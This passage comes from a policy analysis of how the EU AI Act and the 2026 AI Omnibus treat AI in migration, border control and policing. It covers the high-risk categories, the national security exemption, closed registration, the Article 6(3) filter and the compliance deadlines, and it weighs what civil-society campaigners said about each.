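Even that protection did not survive trilogue. The final ban covers only workplaces and education, as EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* sets out, and has an exception for medical and safety reasons. It therefore normally stops a border force from using emotion recognition on its own guards, but not on the people they interview.

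| The coalition's demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban individual risk profiling in migration | High-risk | High-risk |
| Ban AI lie detectors in migration | Emotion recognition banned in border management | High-risk |
| Ban forecasting used to prevent migration | Not banned | Not banned |
| Make other forecasting high-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk, unless it assesses individuals |
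| Make biometric identity scanners high-risk | High-risk | High-risk in migration control |
| Make border surveillance high-risk | High-risk | High-risk if it detects people for border control |
| Make evidence assessment high-risk | High-risk | High-risk, except for some preparatory tools |
| Apply the Act to AI in the large-scale databases | Yes, after a delay | Yes, but existing systems have until the end of 2030 |
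| Add a recital on refugee law | Added | Added |

The Act's text fully meets the demand in the last row. *Recital 60* (2024) states that governments and EU bodies must never use AI to circumvent the Refugee Convention or infringe non-refoulement. But a recital only guides how courts read a law and creates no duty of its own.

### What Annex III now covers

Most of what the coalition said was missing from Annex III is now there. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page gives examples of what the migration entries include. Drones and towers that alert a patrol to people approaching the border are high-risk unless they serve only search and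 rescue. Software that guesses an applicant's origin from their speech is also high-risk.

The examples also show that the Act permits a system to rank visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying, "using nationality and similar proxies", unless it amounts to social scoring. An EU country could therefore introduce its own version of the British visa-streaming tool without breaching Article 5, though it would have to meet the high-risk duties. Those duties also cover ETIAS-style profiling, even if AI only finds the patterns and ordinary software applies them to travellers.

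Forecasting is the clearest omission from the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The annex does not cover systems that predict migration flows without assessing identifiable people, so the asylum agency's tool would not be subject to the high-risk requirements, whether a reception office or a coastguard used the results. The Commission reasons that the relevant entry concerns risks posed by individuals. That is a fair reading of the text, but it does not address the coalition's concern that a forecast about a group can determine how border guards treat everyone in it.

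Some of the other boundaries are thin:

- A system that flags cars with unusually long journeys is not high-risk if it assesses only the vehicle, even if guards routinely check the passengers afterwards.
- Cameras in a reception centre are high-risk if they track people, but not if they only detect a crowd surge. Centaur, a surveillance system in Greek island camps that flags supposed threats, could fall on either side depending on the function.
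- Software that analyses a phone to test an asylum seeker's story is high-risk. Software that merely extracts all the location data may be exempt as a "preparatory task", although the Berlin court's objection was to the search of the phone, which happens in both cases.

### The databases and the 2030 deadline

The large-scale databases hold data on visa applicants, asylum seekers, travellers and wanted people. The coalition's letter put their planned capacity at more than 300 million records. The letter called Article 83 a "blanket exemption". Kilpatrick and Jones described it more exactly as exempting AI systems already in service by a cut-off date, unless a later change in the law significantly altered their design or purpose. A system that entered service in time could have stayed outside the Act indefinitely.

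The coalition argued that this undermined the whole law, since the Commission either doubted that its own systems could meet the standards or thought the EU should not have to follow them. Access Now wanted legislators to amend or delete Article 83.

The final rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, replaced the exemption with a deadline. AI components that enter service in these databases before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030, though the prohibitions in Article 5 apply to them regardless. This improves on the 2021 text, but people will still face years of processing before the safeguards take effect.

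The databases' special treatment has also become less important. Other high-risk systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030 to comply, only five months less than the databases. The AI Omnibus also gave new systems more time by moving the start of the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. A border force that bought a lie detector today would not yet have any high-risk duties under the Act.

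### What is in use in 2026

The EU's new border systems are taking effect before those duties. The Migration Pact has applied since 12 June 2026. Its screening rules require authorities to identify people who cross the border irregularly, check their health, and assess whether they pose a security risk. The new version of Eurodac, the asylum database, stores facial images as well as fingerprints, including those of children from the age of six. The Pact gives governments more biometric data to search, though it doesn't require them to use AI lie detectors or risk scores.

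The Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU, began operating in October 2025. The EU scheduled ETIAS, which uses automated screening rules, for the last quarter of 2026. Both dates fall before August 2027, so any AI in these systems has until the 2030 deadline to comply.

Outsiders struggle to find out which other systems border forces use. AlgorithmWatch spent 18 months examining EU-funded border research, including projects on automated risk assessment and drone swarms. Its *No Access to Border Tech* says the EU's research agency often withheld or redacted documents, citing security and commercial interests. In November 2026 the Protect Not Surveil coalition launched *Digital Borders Exposed*, an online map showing which technologies authorities use, where they use them and which EU laws permit them.

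In March 2026, Access Now's *From cooperation to complicity* also examined the suppliers, mapping more than 450 companies and 600 products at industry events held by Frontex, Europol and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large-scale databases. The products fell mainly into three groups: biometric gates and mobile scanners, airborne surveillance, and software that analyses large datasets to assess people or make predictions. Airbus, Idemia and Thales were among the companies that attended most often.

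The agencies set the themes of these events and choose who presents, so the list is good evidence of what they are interested in buying, but much weaker evidence of what they use. Access Now acknowledges that taking part doesn't mean a company won a contract. The list also includes warehouse services and medical escorts for deportation flights.

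## What do the Act's exemptions for police, migration authorities and national security allow?

Even after the high-risk duties begin, outsiders will struggle to find out which systems border forces use, because police and migration authorities may register them out of public view. The campaign was already objecting to this when the European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. Access Now's press release that day, *The EU AI Act* (2024), called the law "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". #ProtectNotSurveil's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) accused legislators of creating a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities. AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint verdict of 3 April to which Daniel Leufer and Caterina Rodelli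 of Access Now contributed, explained this accusation in more detail.

Campaigners had tried to prevent this outcome with open letters in autumn 2023. Access Now said in its press release that Parliament entered the final negotiations with "a very strong text" and then gave way.

The provisions the coalition attacked differ a good deal in how much they remove.

| Provision | What it removes | What still applies | Who can check |
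|---|---|---|---|
| National security, Article 2(3) | The whole Act, including its prohibitions | Human rights law, national law and often EU data protection law | Mainly the courts |
| Registration, Article 49(4) | The public entry | A shorter entry in a closed section | The Commission and national supervisors |
| Impact assessment, Article 27 | The published summary | The assessment itself | National supervisors, with an exception for emergencies |
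| High-risk filter, Article 6(3) | High-risk duties, if the provider finds no significant risk | Documentation and registration | National supervisors, on request |
| Exports | Any ban or safeguards for systems sold only outside the EU | Export-control law | National licensing authorities |

### Is national security a blanket exemption?

Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems from the Act insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers both public bodies and private companies. AlgorithmWatch warned that a government could therefore invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without assessing its effect on rights or checking whether it discriminates.

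Governments rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the final text, published by the Council of the EU, also cites the operational needs of security work and the national rules that already govern it. For military systems, ECNL (2022), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, instead quotes a draft from Slovenia's Council presidency saying that public international law is the better framework for lethal force. Domestic security work depends much more on each country's own rules, and AlgorithmWatch complained that there were no clear national procedures for checking whether a claimed threat was real.

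#ProtectNotSurveil called the provision "in essence a blanket exemption" that governments could use for "any activity they deem relevant" to national security. The text is narrower than that. Under Recital 24, a system sold for both national security and law enforcement must comply with the Act. Its scope also depends on the purpose of each use, so an interior ministry doesn't gain an exemption just by transferring a system to its intelligence service.

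The EU Court of Justice has also limited what counts as national security. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the Court interprets security exceptions to EU law strictly, as in *Commission v Poland*. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court described national security as preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. Serious crime and the general risk of disturbances belong to public security, which the Act covers. Under this definition, ordinary irregular migration and most demonstrations would not qualify as national security matters. But the boundary is hard to apply, because a terrorist threat can concern both national and public security.

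Access Now said that the national security exemption in Article 2(3) was broader than the EU treaties allow. This claim has some support in *La Quadrature du Net*, where the EU Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only what the state does itself, so EU law applies when a government makes private companies do the work. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, and Vogiatzoglou concludes that it arguably contradicts the case law.

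A plausible reply is that the Court was deciding how far existing EU privacy rules reached. The treaty limits what the EU may regulate, but it doesn't obviously require every new law to extend to that limit. Legislators may therefore have been free to write a wider exemption into the AI Act than the treaty required, though only the Court can settle this.

Even if Article 2(3) is valid, it doesn't displace other laws. According to Verfassungsblog, EU data protection law still applies if an intelligence service uses personal data that a private company or the police first collected. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. These laws can make a surveillance programme illegal, but they don't impose the AI Act's requirements for testing, documentation and registration.

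### A drone that changes purpose

Suppose a border force buys drones from a company, with software that detects people approaching the border and alerts a patrol. The system is high-risk, so once the relevant duties apply, the company must test and document it, and the border force must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register its use. After a bombing near the border, the interior ministry declares the flights a matter of national security.

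If the drones now search only for the group behind the bombing, those flights fall outside the Act, even though the software is the same. Recital 24 expressly allows this for systems first sold for civilian or law enforcement purposes. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the recital's wording, the border force would need no impact assessment or registration for the new flights. The company would still have its own duties as long as it sold the drones for border policing.

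If the drones also report ordinary irregular crossings, they are no longer used exclusively for an exempt purpose, and the Act applies to that work. It applies again if they go back to routine patrols, even temporarily. The same rule covers a military drone that a border force borrows for policing, so the force must make sure the system complies, whatever it is labelled.

It would be much harder to prove that only the label had changed. A supervisor might notice that the border force had stopped registering its use of the drones, but the ministry could refuse to say what it was using them to find. If the ministry had called the system a national security tool from the start, there might never have been a register entry, and the supervisor might have no reason to ask. The coalition overstates what the text permits, but it has a good case that the limits of the exemption will be difficult to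 enforce.

Vogiatzoglou is more optimistic that the market will keep many systems subject to the provider's duties. Security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers, and a separate product built solely to avoid the Act may not be profitable. Market pressure wouldn't preserve the border force's duties in the drone example, because the same compliant product can serve both purposes.

### What police and migration authorities may keep secret

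The Act still covers ordinary policing and border control, but requires much less public disclosure about them. Other public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in a public EU database. Article 49(4) (European Commission, *Article 49*) places entries on biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and national supervisory authorities can see.

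The closed entries are also shorter. Under that article, providers leave out the description of the system's data and operating logic, which the European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists among the information otherwise required. The police force or asylum office gives only its contact details, those of the person filing the entry, and a link to the provider's entry. It leaves out the summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments, so a supervisor can see from the database that an authority uses a system, but not what the authority thinks the risks are.

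There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because smugglers who know which part of a border a camera tower covers can choose another route. This justifies hiding locations and technical settings, but not the existence of every system. For example, Germany's asylum office uses dialect software on applicants who know they are being recorded. Its use of the software is already public, so a public entry seems unlikely to give anything away.

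Statewatch's *Automating Authority* traces some of these exemptions to police lobbying. European police chiefs publicly called for special treatment in May 2022. The European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior officers, also lobbied governments in private. A Europol document obtained by Statewatch says this work "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on the duty to publish systems in use. Lobbyists tend to exaggerate their influence, but the final Act did give the police an exemption from that duty.

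#ProtectNotSurveil said that the closed database would make it "impossible" for affected people and journalists to know where authorities use AI. That is too strong, since procurement records and court cases reveal some systems, and the coalition has since published its own map of border technology. For live remote biometric identification, the Commission must also publish annual reports based on national figures. But a traveller who suspects that software contributed to a refusal at the border has no public register to consult.

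The assessment of fundamental rights is still compulsory. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the authority using the system must send the results to its supervisor. It may be excused only from sending them, when the emergency procedure in Article 46(1) applies, for example for exceptional reasons of public security. AlgorithmWatch also criticised the assessment itself because deployers must list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Negotiators also removed the duty to consult affected people.

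Those weaknesses apply to other deployers too, but in most public services outsiders can at least read a summary of the assessment and object if it is poor. For police and migration authorities, that scrutiny falls mainly to data protection authorities, which Statewatch describes as underfunded. Statewatch adds that police and migration authorities have some control over supervisors' access to technical documents. Ireland has opted out of some of the Act's policing provisions, including the restrictions on live biometric identification, though data protection law still applies there.

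### The filter for listed systems

A system's appearance in Annex III doesn't always make it high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that it poses no significant risk if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it
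- it prepares material for an assessment

Access Now called this "a glaring loophole", and the coalition blamed industry lobbying for it. Providers in every listed area, including employment and education, can use it, so it is only partly evidence of a separate regime for the police.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a company can't use the filter to exempt software that scores visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay. The software that extracts location data from asylum seekers' phones is more likely to qualify, because it may count as preparatory.

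A provider that uses the filter must document its reasoning, register the system and give the documents to the authorities on request. AlgorithmWatch said that the duty to explain the exemption in the public database would not apply to systems for police and migration authorities. This is correct, but the provider must still file an entry in the closed section. The entry doesn't identify which of the four conditions the provider relied on, so a supervisor has to ask for the documents to find out.

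### Exports and foreign systems

The Act doesn't stop EU companies from exporting systems that they cannot sell in the EU, such as emotion recognition for schools. High-risk systems made only for export don't have to meet the Act's safeguards either. #ProtectNotSurveil cited China and the Occupied Palestinian Territories as places where European surveillance technology had contributed to human rights violations. Separate EU rules on dual-use goods let national authorities require licences for some surveillance exports, but they don't generally ban exports of systems that Article 5 prohibits.

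The Act's individual rights also have a territorial limit. Statewatch notes that someone applying for a visa from abroad can't use the Act's right to an explanation of a decision made with AI, although data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may provide such a right. The consulate still has duties when it uses a high-risk system.

Statewatch also warns of "data-laundering", in which European police send data to a foreign or international body and receive results from an AI system that doesn't have to comply with the Act. Its example is INSIGHT, an analysis platform Interpol is developing. The exemption for such cooperation requires adequate safeguards, but Statewatch objects that the text doesn't specify who decides whether they are adequate. Recital 22 gives that task to the authorities that supervise the police, and states that European recipients remain accountable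 for how they use the results. However, a recital is only guidance, so the objection is still partly valid.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

In its AI Omnibus proposal, the European Commission promised a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act. It wanted to abolish the duty in Article 49(2) to register systems that providers had declared not high-risk. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning, but EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) pointed out that authorities might not have known which companies to ask for the documents. In February 2026, Access Now fought to keep the duty, and it survived the negotiations that ended on 7 May.

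However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted Omnibus, shortened the entries by deleting the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. Public entries must still identify the condition on which the provider relied. Police and migration entries had never included the reasons, so they lose only the list of countries, but that loss matters to a coalition trying to trace a border system from one country to another.

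The Omnibus postponed the Annex III duties to December 2027, but not the part of the Act that contains the registration rules. Those rules depend on the classification rules in Article 6, which the Omnibus did postpone, so registration probably has little practical effect until then.

The EU text's August 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities already use also applies to new units of an existing model, if the design hasn't changed significantly. A border force could buy another unit of a 2027 drone system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. EDRi warned that such rules encourage companies to put products on the market before the duties begin.

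Parliament and the Council justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. This is a good reason to postpone duties that depend on those standards, such as accuracy testing. The delay also applies to the fundamental rights assessment, where the justification is weaker because an asylum office could begin the assessment without an agreed technical standard for the software.

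The Omnibus kept these assessments but lets authorities reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, which avoids duplicated work when the two cover the same risk. EDRi worries that authorities will treat the data protection assessment as sufficient, although software can discriminate even when it handles personal data lawfully. The Omnibus also requires equality bodies and other rights watchdogs to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The watchdogs keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

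EDRi, Access Now and seven other organisations called the Omnibus "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply" and asked MEPs to reject it. Parliament approved it on 16 June. The adopted text says that the simpler registration rules strike a better balance "without undermining the protection" in the Act, and that registration remains crucial for public accountability. EDRi and its partners also valued a public register, but wanted it to show why a company had exempted its own product.
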